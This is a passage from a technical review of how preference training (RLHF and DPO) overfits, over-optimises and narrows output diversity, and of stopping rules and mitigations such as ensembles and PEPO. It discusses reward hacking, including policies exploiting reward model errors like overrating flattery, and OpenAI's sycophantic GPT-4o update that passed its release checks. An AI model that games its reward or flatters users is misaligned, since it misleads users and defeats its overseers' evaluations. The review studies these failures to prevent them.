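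*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked the diversity of image generators' outputs during DPO training. Standard DPO produced less varied images than the paper's own method throughout, and the gap widened over time. Text models may behave differently because they use a different architecture and a different version of the loss.

These studies all find that diversity usually keeps falling as training continues, but they don't establish how quickly it falls when a chat model trains on human comparisons. To measure that, developers could save a checkpoint of the policy every few hundred updates, sample 16 responses from each checkpoint to each prompt in a fixed set, and plot the semantic distance between responses against both the epoch and the KL divergence from the reference model.

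### Losing the ability to take another view

A model that gives the same answer every time could still be useful if it changed its answer on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether continued training also damages this ability. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For six such values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested saved checkpoints on new questions.

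They asked each question in two ways. The neutral version showed which side the model took by default. The other version described one side's principle and told the model to follow it. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it could follow both sides when asked.

Within a small fraction of the first epoch of supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. Their steerability started high but declined as training continued. When steering failed, they chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt asked for. Training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF produced the same two effects. With a weaker KL penalty, steerability was lower after the same number of steps. The study is therefore the most direct evidence that longer DPO training narrows what a text model says, although it measured which side the model took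 rather than the variety of whole responses.

The default collapse is unsurprising, because the training labels always favoured the same side. The loss of steerability is more worrying, because nothing in the data called for ignoring instructions. Dierking and colleagues found that the models mostly failed to recognise which option matched the requested side, and rarely recognised it but refused to choose it. Fine-tuning the models only to recognise matching options restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

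The effect is probably weaker in commercial models, whose preference data covers many topics and rarely favours the same side every time. Free-form answers also stayed diverse for longer than multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the requested option could still argue for it in their own words, until further training reduced that ability too.

### Lost variety and lost error

Some of the lost diversity may be harmless because it consists of wrong answers. If a base model answers a maths problem in 16 ways and eight of them are wrong, a model that removes the wrong answers is less varied but more useful. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all responses and among only the correct ones.

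Suppose training reduces the diversity of all responses from 0.30 to 0.12, a fall of 0.18, and the diversity of correct responses from 0.20 to 0.11, a fall of 0.09. Half of the loss is then narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from removing errors. The real proportions varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that was narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable formats (IFEval) | 83% |
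| Maths problems | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The objection mostly holds for programs but mostly fails for instructions. Even for programs, the small shares may understate the narrowing, because sentence embeddings capture poorly how code works. A comparison of program structure showed that Think's correct HumanEval solutions were very similar.

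When a model's correct answers become less diverse, developers gain less from drawing several answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model trained on maths both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 answers raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

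Stories have no correct answer, so the same split isn't possible. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell 63%, from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. But a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so someone who wants only one story is better off with a trained model.

But that win rate can't show whether the lost stories were bad. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it would have missed any repetition across the full set. The base model is a weak baseline because it has never been trained to follow a request. Supervised fine-tuning alone might account for much of the improvement. A better test would discard the poor stories from each model and compare the variety of the rest. Shypula and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found that preference-tuned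 models kept more diversity among their high-quality outputs, which supports the objection.

The objection is weakest for questions that reasonable people disagree about. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, and errors are unlikely to explain most of that loss. Semantic distance measures differences between texts, not between opinions, so it is less clear what the model lost. In a separate test for contradictions, Think's PRISM answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Think may have kept a range of views in similar wording, or it may have been inconsistent.

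## Choosing when to stop with held-out checks

Some of the models described so far peaked within the first quarter of an epoch, while others were still improving in their third epoch. Any fixed number of epochs will therefore be wrong for some runs, so developers need held-out checks to decide when to stop.

### The procedure

1. Divide the prompts into a training set, a validation set and a test set, keeping all the responses and comparisons that belong to one prompt in the same set.
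2. Decide in advance what to measure, how often to measure it, and how many checks without improvement will end the run.
3. Save checkpoints several times within each epoch, not only at its end.
4. Score each checkpoint on the validation set.
5. Stop when, say, three checks in a row fail to beat the best score so far, and go back to the checkpoint that achieved it.
6. Score that checkpoint once on the test set and report this result.

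Checking only at the end of each epoch would have been too late for many of Rafailov and colleagues' DPO policies. For RLHF, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores shows how closely a developer needs to hit the peak. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is d(α − β log d), and it peaks at a distance d* where the gain is βd*. If training stops at c times that distance, the gain is

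c × d* × (α − β log d* − β log c) = βd* × c(1 − log c)

The share of the best possible gain that remains is c(1 − log c), whatever α and β are. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping after half the ideal number of steps would therefore keep 85% of the best possible gain. Training for twice the ideal number would keep 61%, and training for about 2.7 times the ideal number would keep none.

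Under this formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late, and missing the peak by 25% in either direction loses only about 3% of it. Ten checkpoints, each at 1.5 times the step count of the one before, would cover steps 50 to 1,900 closely enough. Noise in the scores will usually cause larger errors than the gaps between checkpoints.

The learning rate complicates comparisons between runs of different lengths. Developers usually lower it gradually over the planned run, so it is still high when a three-epoch run finishes its first epoch. A run planned for one epoch may end with a better model than the checkpoint saved at that point. If the checks support stopping after one epoch, training again with a one-epoch schedule is worthwhile.

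### Duplicates make extra epochs look useful

A ranking of nine summaries of the beach post contains 36 comparisons. If developers shuffle all their comparisons and hold out a tenth, three or four of the 36 will typically end up in the validation set. The summaries in them will almost certainly also appear in the training set, paired with other summaries. A reward model that has memorised a score for each of the nine can order the held-out pairs correctly without learning anything about summaries in general. Longer training strengthens this memorisation, so held-out accuracy rises.

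Suppose a fifth of the validation comparisons overlap with the training data in this way. After one epoch, the reward model gets 75% of the overlapping comparisons right and 70% of the others. After two epochs, it gets 95% of the overlapping ones right but only 68% of the others. Accuracy on the full validation set rises from 71.0% to 73.4%, so the developers choose the second-epoch model even though it is worse at judging new text.

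Splitting by prompt prevents this overlap, but different prompts can still be near-copies. One customer may send the same instructions hundreds of times, each time with a different document attached. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and put each user's prompts into only one of the three sets.

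Developers who inherit a dataset with an unknown history can search the training set for a close match to each validation item, then report results separately for items with and without a match. If a second epoch improves results only on items with a match, the improvement probably comes from memorization alone.

### The best of many checkpoints looks better than it is

Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 60% against a baseline. A judge compares each one with the baseline on 256 prompts, which gives each measured win rate a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. The highest of ten independent measurements is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring checkpoint will appear to win about 65% of comparisons.

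The inflation is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts raises every score together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner appears to be at about 63%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score still makes sense, since there is no better information about them. But that score is a biased estimate of the checkpoint's quality, so the procedure needs a third set of prompts.

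The bias also distorts comparisons between methods. If a paper reports the best of 20 checkpoints for a new method but only the last checkpoint for the baseline, the new method has an advantage even if the two are equally good.

### What each signal detects

| Signal | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's validation loss | Overfitting, including overconfidence | Errors that training and validation labels share | Low: scoring existing text |
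| Reward model's validation accuracy | Worse ranking of responses | Overconfidence and shared errors | Low: same scores as the loss |
| DPO evaluation loss | Overfitting to the comparisons | Quality of the policy's own responses | Low: scoring existing text |
| Second reward model | Exploitation of errors peculiar to the first | Errors that both reward models share | Medium: another reward model and more labels |
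| Judged win rate | Over-optimisation that the judge can recognise | The judge's own biases, and repetition across responses | Medium with a language model as judge, high with people |
| KL budget | Drift from the reference model | Whether the drift did good or harm | Very low in PPO, which already tracks it |
| Output entropy | Narrower choice of the next token | Similar ideas in different words, and quality | Very low: uses next-token probabilities |
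| Diversity of repeated samples | Diversity collapse | Whether the lost responses were good | Medium: many responses to each prompt |

No row covers overfitting, over-optimisation and diversity collapse together. A developer tuning a chat model would need at least a judged win rate and a measure of diversity, along with validation loss for any separate reward model.

### When validation loss and quality disagree

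InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning ran for 16 epochs, and people's ratings kept improving even though validation loss showed overfitting after the first. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have left them with a model that people liked less.

The loss measures how much probability the model gives to one person's exact words. Suppose a held-out summary of the beach post begins with "Meeting". After one epoch the model gives this word a probability of 5%, which adds 3.0 to the loss. Several epochs later the model nearly always begins with "First" and gives "Meeting" only 1%, which adds 4.6, even though the summary it writes may be better than before.

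But the rising loss means the model gives less probability to other people's wording, which may be a sign that its responses have become less varied. Neither reward model scores nor human ratings of single responses would reveal this. The maths model in *When RL Fails after SFT* lost most of its entropy during fine-tuning while its success rate on a single attempt kept rising. InstructGPT's developers were right to prefer ratings to loss if they wanted good single responses, but those ratings didn't measure how much variety the model lost in the extra epochs.

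DPO's evaluation loss has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the policy ranks responses that other models wrote. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using DPO with β = 0.1 and low-rank tuning. The models' win rates against their starting versions rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and checkpoints with higher losses often had better win rates. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found that the DPO objective barely predicts win rate, and Zephyr improved after it had fitted its training labels perfectly.

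Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping "is not an option" for DPO, because developers can't monitor the quality of generated responses during training. They use this to argue for their method, PEPO, which combines several policies trained on separate parts of the data. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that evaluation loss is a poor signal for when to stop.

The PEPO experiments show that monitoring quality is possible. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch, generated answers to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and had Llama 3 70B, an open model running on their own hardware, compare the answers with the starting model's. With an 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging PEPO's answers took about 30 minutes on one GPU. An epoch of ordinary training took 3.6 hours, so one check per epoch would add about 14% to training time. The increase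 would be smaller for plain DPO, which generates answers faster. The check could also run on a separate GPU while training continues.

Using fewer prompts per check allows more frequent checks in the same total time. Four checks per epoch on 200 prompts each take about as long as one check on 805. At a win rate of 70%, the smaller sample raises the standard error from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, which is still small enough to detect a large drop.

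Barla and colleagues used this kind of selection when they compared PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. They reported each method at its best epoch, which they picked using the same 805 prompts. On the Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, while the other methods won 70.7% and 69.7%. Picking the best epoch inflates all three figures, probably by no more than about two points each, so it is unlikely to explain PEPO's lead.

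PEPO may still be better, because early stopping can only select from the policies DPO reaches during training, and PEPO may reach a better one. A direct test would stop DPO at its highest win rate on validation prompts and compare that policy with PEPO on new prompts, using a judge from a different model family.

### Other labellers and a second reward model

A reward model may learn the tastes of the particular people who labelled its data, and held-out prompts can't show whether it has. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. They rotated the held-out group and repeated the training with three random seeds. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the held-out group.

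The reward models beat the 50% accuracy of guessing by about seven-eighths as much with new people as with the labellers they were trained on. They had therefore learned mostly shared preferences, plus a few specific to individuals. The team also hired labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. However, they came from the same suppliers, and labellers with similar backgrounds and instructions may share blind spots that changing the individuals wouldn't reveal.

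Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied the same idea to the policy in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, tuned a policy against one, and used the other only to score the policy's responses. The two scores agreed at first but later diverged, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

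The method works because the two reward models have different accidental errors. Each score can be written as

score = true quality + shared error + accidental error

A policy tuned against the first reward model raises all three parts of that model's score. Exploiting the first model's accidental errors doesn't raise the second model's score, because the two models' accidental errors are unrelated. But exploiting an error they share, such as overrating flattery, raises both scores, so the scores can agree perfectly while the responses get worse.

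It makes more sense to stop when the second score stops rising than to stop just because there is a gap between the scores. In Gao and colleagues' example with normally distributed noise, a third of every gain in the optimised score was noise, yet quality kept rising. The second score would then rise two-thirds as fast as the first, so the gap would widen from the beginning.

Splitting the data also makes each reward model worse, because each has only half the comparisons. Developers could use the split models to find the best stopping point and then train a final reward model on all the data. But a better reward model moves the peak later, so the stopping point found with the split models would probably be somewhat too early.

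### KL divergence as a budget

Some developers limit drift instead of measuring quality. They can stop training at a chosen KL divergence or use a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy near that value. In the idealised setting described earlier, training longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so the two approaches should give similar results.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training policies with different KL penalties, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the score from the reward model being optimised but made no measurable difference to the gold score. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". They warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

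If the result holds more widely, a KL penalty doesn't remove the need for held-out checks. Someone still has to find the right penalty strength, and each value tried requires a separate training run, whereas a single run without a penalty passes through many possible stopping points. A penalty does limit the damage if nobody stops the run in time.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much the policy has changed in ways that matter. As Gao and colleagues point out, some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot within a tight KL budget. The peak moves with the size of the reward model and the amount of data, so a budget that worked in one project is only a starting point for another.

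### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that guarantees training stops before the true reward falls. The rule requires no judge during training, but the developer must know roughly how wrong the reward model could be.

Suppose a policy can write only three summaries, A, B and C, and starts by writing each a third of the time. The reward model overrates A:

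| Summary | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The fastest way to raise the average score is to move probability from C to A and B, with A getting twice as much as B. When C has none left, the policy writes A 56% of the time and B 44%, and the average true reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.78. After that, the score can rise only by moving probability from B to A. If training continues until the policy always writes A, the score rises from 0.91 to 1, but the true reward falls to 0.6.

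The score rises much more slowly in the second stage, and the rule uses this as a warning. It compares the gain in score with the distance the policy has moved, treating the policy's probabilities as a point in space. Training should stop as soon as

gain in score / distance moved < sin(θ) × the fastest possible rate

Here θ is an upper limit on the angle between the true rewards and the reward model's scores, after subtracting the average from each list. An angle of 0° means that both rank all policies identically. In the example the angle is 34°, so the rule stops training when the score's rate of increase falls below 56% of the fastest possible rate. Moving probability from B to A raises the score at 19% of that fastest rate, so training ends where the true reward is highest.

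The sine comes from the geometry. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the direction in which the score rises fastest, the score rises at cos(φ) times its fastest rate. The direction in which true reward rises fastest could be up to θ further from the policy's direction. The movement might therefore lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos(φ) < sin(θ).

Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the limit on the angle is correct, the true reward can't fall before the rule stops training. If the rate of gain also only decreases during training, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy along the path. For tasks with several steps, the rule replaces the response probabilities with occupancy measures, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight.

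They tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With the rule, it never fell. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to stop training if any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still be rising.

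The guarantee disappears if the limit on the angle is too low. In the example, a developer who assumed an angle of at most 10° would continue until the policy always wrote A. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but experts can judge only the responses they have been shown. Commenters on the Alignment Forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the paper, object that the worst failures occur when the measure breaks down completely. One cites a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. Before the farms existed, comparing the bounty with its purpose would not have shown how badly it could fail.

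Another commenter doubts that reinforcement learning on language models resembles the steepest path through the space of occupancy measures. Even if it does, a language model's occupancy measure has an entry for every possible next token after every possible partial response, so developers would have to estimate it from samples. That takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. For now, the rule is more useful for explaining why quality peaks than for choosing a checkpoint.

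### Entropy as a warning sign

Entropy takes much less work to measure. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for warning signs in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models for one epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss related to SLiC, using six settings of each, and checked progress every 50 steps. An epoch on UltraFeedback was about 1,950 steps. They used a separate reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

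The first sign was a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose and then fell, and the fall often began when answers stopped improving. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the falling probability of the preferred responses. Suppose a token from the preferred response starts at 80% and the only alternative at 20%, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. As DPO lowers the first token's probability, entropy rises, reaching 1 bit when the two are equally likely. If the alternative then reaches 80%, entropy is back to 0.72 bits, but the more likely token is no longer the one from the preferred response.

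With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising even after quality began to fall. The warning sign was a drop in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which means the policy was choosing unlikely tokens more often. This can make a model switch languages mid-answer. The variety of wording across prompts also kept increasing as answers got worse, so greater diversity did not prove that training was going well.

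Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but they didn't test such a rule. Their curves instead support watching for the point where entropy stops rising and starts to fall. Entropy rises and then falls through the same values, so a threshold above the starting value would end training immediately, and one below it would end training well after the peak. They also note that some prompts, such as a request for a random number, call for high entropy, so developers should compare entropy on the same kinds of prompts across checkpoints.

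The turning point is unlikely to help with PPO, because entropy fell steadily in the ByteDance experiment and didn't show when quality would peak. A developer can therefore use entropy as a reason to generate and judge some responses sooner, but not as a substitute for judging them.

### Letting software stop the run

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic stopping rule for companies that train many models on shared hardware. The rule ends an RLHF run when its held-out evaluation score falls twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to another job.

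The stopping rule was tested on simulated RLHF runs. In 60% of them, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it rose to the end. The rule received a noisy score after every 15% of a run. It stopped 99.3% of the runs that were going to decline and 1.5% of those that kept improving. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were declining ones. A rule that waited for training loss to level off stopped only 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the improving ones, because loss levelled off in both kinds.

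The rule's performance depends heavily on its settings. When it required four consecutive falls, it almost never stopped a run, because few checks remained after the peak. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% for checks after every 15% and less than 1% for checks after every 30%. With much noisier scores, the share of stopped runs that were really declining fell to 81%, and the rule missed 30% of the declining runs.

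These figures are weak evidence of how well the rule would work on real models. In the simulation every healthy run keeps improving, so two falls in a row are rare unless something is wrong. Real runs often level off. If quality is constant and the noise in each score is independent, there is a 77% chance of two consecutive falls somewhere in ten checks. Stopping on a plateau does little harm if the run would not have improved again, but it would be a mistake if a second epoch would have helped. Comparing each score with the best so far, and requiring a difference larger than the noise, would be more reliable.

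Zhang and colleagues say the main remaining step is to test the rule on records of real training runs. The simulation also assumes that the evaluation score differs from true quality only by random noise, and no rule for reading the score can compensate for an evaluation that measures the wrong thing.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of this problem in a public chatbot. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before a release. OpenAI used automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups.

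The automated evaluations and the A/B test generally came out well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. The company chose the favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was only partly independent of training, because it measured users' short-term reactions to the model, as did the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings OpenAI had trained on. Its users had not supplied those ratings, so the test could reveal overfitting to the particular people who had. But people in general tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, and the test could not reveal this tendency because its users shared it.

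A more useful test would have measured something other than approval, such as whether the model's assessment of a bad plan changed when the same plan was presented as the user's own and as a stranger's. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

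## Changes to training that reduce overfitting and preserve diversity

Besides stopping at a good checkpoint, developers can change the training itself by using a different loss, several reward models or newer comparisons. These changes address different problems, and some that make reward estimates safer may also make a model's outputs less varied.

### Scoring with several reward models

Since different reward models make different accidental errors, developers can optimise a policy against several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

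- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose the five models score an ordinary summary of the beach post at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and score a summary that only repeats "What should I do?" at −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The bad summary has the higher mean, 0.6 to 0.5, because one model mistakenly gave it 3.0. The ordinary summary ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 0.4 to −0.3, or the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 0.50 to −0.13.

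Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With reward models of 44 million parameters, using an ensemble to choose the best of 12,500 responses gave a final gold score about 75% higher than using a single reward model. Without label noise, the advantage was about 30%. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules for combining scores did not.

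With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

An ensemble takes more compute because five reward models must score every response. Its main limitation is that models trained on the same labels share errors, such as rewarding invented detail. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) cites later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

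### Keeping the reward model's language ability

A reward model's last layer is new and starts with random weights, so in the first updates it sends misleading gradients back into the rest of the network. They can distort the hidden states, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes its output. Yang and colleagues, whose LoRA reward models levelled off in their second epoch, protect the hidden states by keeping the old last layer alongside the new one and training both:

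loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The text-generation loss can be a DPO loss or a loss that raises the probability of the preferred responses. The simpler version, which only raises that probability, was the most stable. The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on held-out comparisons from its training collection, Unified-Feedback, and on two collections it had not trained on.

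| Training comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Plain | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Plain | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

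On both unfamiliar collections, the regularised model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the plain model trained on ten times as many. It also matched or beat the ensemble in nearly every test, and it requires training and running only one model. Freezing the hidden states entirely worked badly, giving 63.8% accuracy on Unified-Feedback, so training does need to change them.

This method makes the reward model less likely to learn a shortcut that works only on its training data. Like an ensemble, it can't correct a preference that all the labels share.

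### Lower scores where data is thin

In Zhu and colleagues' three-armed bandit, a bad response won its only comparison by chance, and its fitted score grew without limit. A pessimistic method lowers scores more when they are more uncertain. If the true margin is 1, an estimate from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.07, and the same formula gives 2.25 for a single comparison. If a rare response appears to lead by 1 after one comparison, subtracting one standard error turns its lead into a deficit of 1.25, so the policy does not shift toward it.

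A policy can stay close to the reference model and still collapse onto a bad response. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, and C is a bad response that won one comparison by luck. A policy that always writes C has a KL divergence of only log 3, or about 1.1, from the reference model. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that DPO can fail in this way however many comparisons it has. The paper's example is a three-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, where DPO's policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best one at least 10% of the time. The proof also covers IPO, so bounding the margin does not prevent the failure either.

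They also describe the opposite error, in which a good response loses its only comparison. Training then makes that response less likely, even if the starting model rightly favoured it. Ordinary pessimism doesn't help, because it also penalises rarely compared responses. Their method, POWER-DL, combines pessimistic scores with labels that change during training, so untrustworthy comparisons gradually stop affecting the policy. Iterative data smoothing weakens labels for a similar reason. POWER-DL scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks.

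A language model has no simple standard error for each response, so pessimistic methods need another measure of uncertainty. PEPO uses disagreement among several DPO policies as that measure.

### PEPO step by step

Barla and colleagues apply the lowest-score rule to DPO, which has no separate reward models to combine:

1. Divide the comparisons into two to four parts of equal size, with none in common.
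2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss, starting from the same reference model.
3. For each possible response, take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it.
4. Rescale these minimums so that they add up to 1.

Since all the policies share a reference model, the lowest probability corresponds to the lowest implicit reward. Suppose C won a chance comparison that is in the second part of the data, and B won one in the first:

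| Summary | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Minimum | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| B | 45% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 45% | 5% | 8% |

The lucky wins for B and C have little effect because each influenced only one policy. The full theory also adjusts each policy's scores to a common scale, which this example leaves out.

A program can sample from the final policy without computing the minimum for every possible response, which would be infeasible. One policy drafts a response, and the program accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by the drafting policy's probability for it. In the example, policy 1 drafts B 45% of the time, and the program accepts one in nine of those drafts. Overall, it accepts 60% of drafts.

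The acceptance rate falls as the policies train longer and move apart. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, it approached zero, and answering the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. They therefore used an approximation that takes the minimum at each token instead of over the whole response, which cut the time to 1.25 hours.

With this approximation, PEPO's win rate rose and levelled off instead of falling as DPO's did. This took three parts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two on the 7-billion-parameter models. Using more than two made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy had less data. With the Mistral model, PEPO reached a win rate of 87.2% against the starting model, compared with 82.8% and 72.4% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation.

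PEPO's guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses of a good policy, while guarantees for DPO also require coverage of bad responses that a good policy would never produce. But the proof treats every response separately, as in a bandit, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is of little use for estimating how many comparisons a real language model needs.

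Training takes little extra memory because the policies share one frozen model and differ only in small LoRA corrections. The result is a rule for combining several policies, so developers can't continue training it as they could a single model. Its answers may also be less varied. In the table, A's share rises from 50% to 83% because the policies differ on all the other answers. Barla and colleagues measured win rates on answers built from the most likely token at each step, and this method can't detect a loss of variety.

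### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Iterated RLHF keeps the comparisons up to date by collecting new ones in each round. Labellers compare new responses from the current policy, then developers train a new reward model and optimise the policy again.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but it stayed positive in later rounds.

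Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. The larger amount of data may partly explain this, but not fully. A policy tuned against a reward model trained only on the latest round held up much better than one tuned against the first reward model, even though the latest round had no more comparisons than the first. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest alone.

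Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was the safest choice. When training instead continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its entropy had fallen, so it produced too few different responses for a better reward model to correct it. Starting from a blend of the previous policy's weights and its earlier weights improved the average from round to round, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

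Each round requires new labels and makes the training set larger. The models tested are also small and their preference labels are fully consistent, so human comparisons might produce smaller gains or take more rounds.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to get some of the benefit of new responses without generating any. They multiply each comparison's DPO loss by a weight:

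w = (policy(a)/reference(a)) × (policy(b)/reference(b))

For each response in a comparison, the method divides the current policy's probability of writing it by the reference model's, then multiplies the two ratios to get the comparison's weight in training. If the reference model writes response A 20% of the time and response B 80%, and the current policy writes them 40% and 60% of the time, the weight is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. If the current policy is half as likely as the reference model to write each response, the weight is 0.25. The method caps the weights because a few very large ones could otherwise dominate training.

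In DPO, the recorded responses often become less likely as training continues. For two responses of 50 tokens each, a 5% fall in every token's probability reduces the weight to 0.6% of its original value. The updates shrink as a result, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping without a held-out set. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts for two epochs. With a β of 0.01, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level, ending at a KL divergence of about 30.

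The benefits were smaller after one epoch of chat training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted model beat the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the weighted model's win rate was 6.3% and DPO's was 5.8%.

The method adds almost no computation, but its derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the data, which is untrue of UltraFeedback, one of the datasets the team used. The weights also don't measure response quality, because they shrink when the policy moves away from the recorded responses, whether its own responses have become better or worse.

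### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference

None of the methods above corrects a narrow training objective. Slocum and colleagues, who traced the narrowing to the single weight β on both entropy and closeness to the reference model, give entropy a weight of its own, written here as τ:
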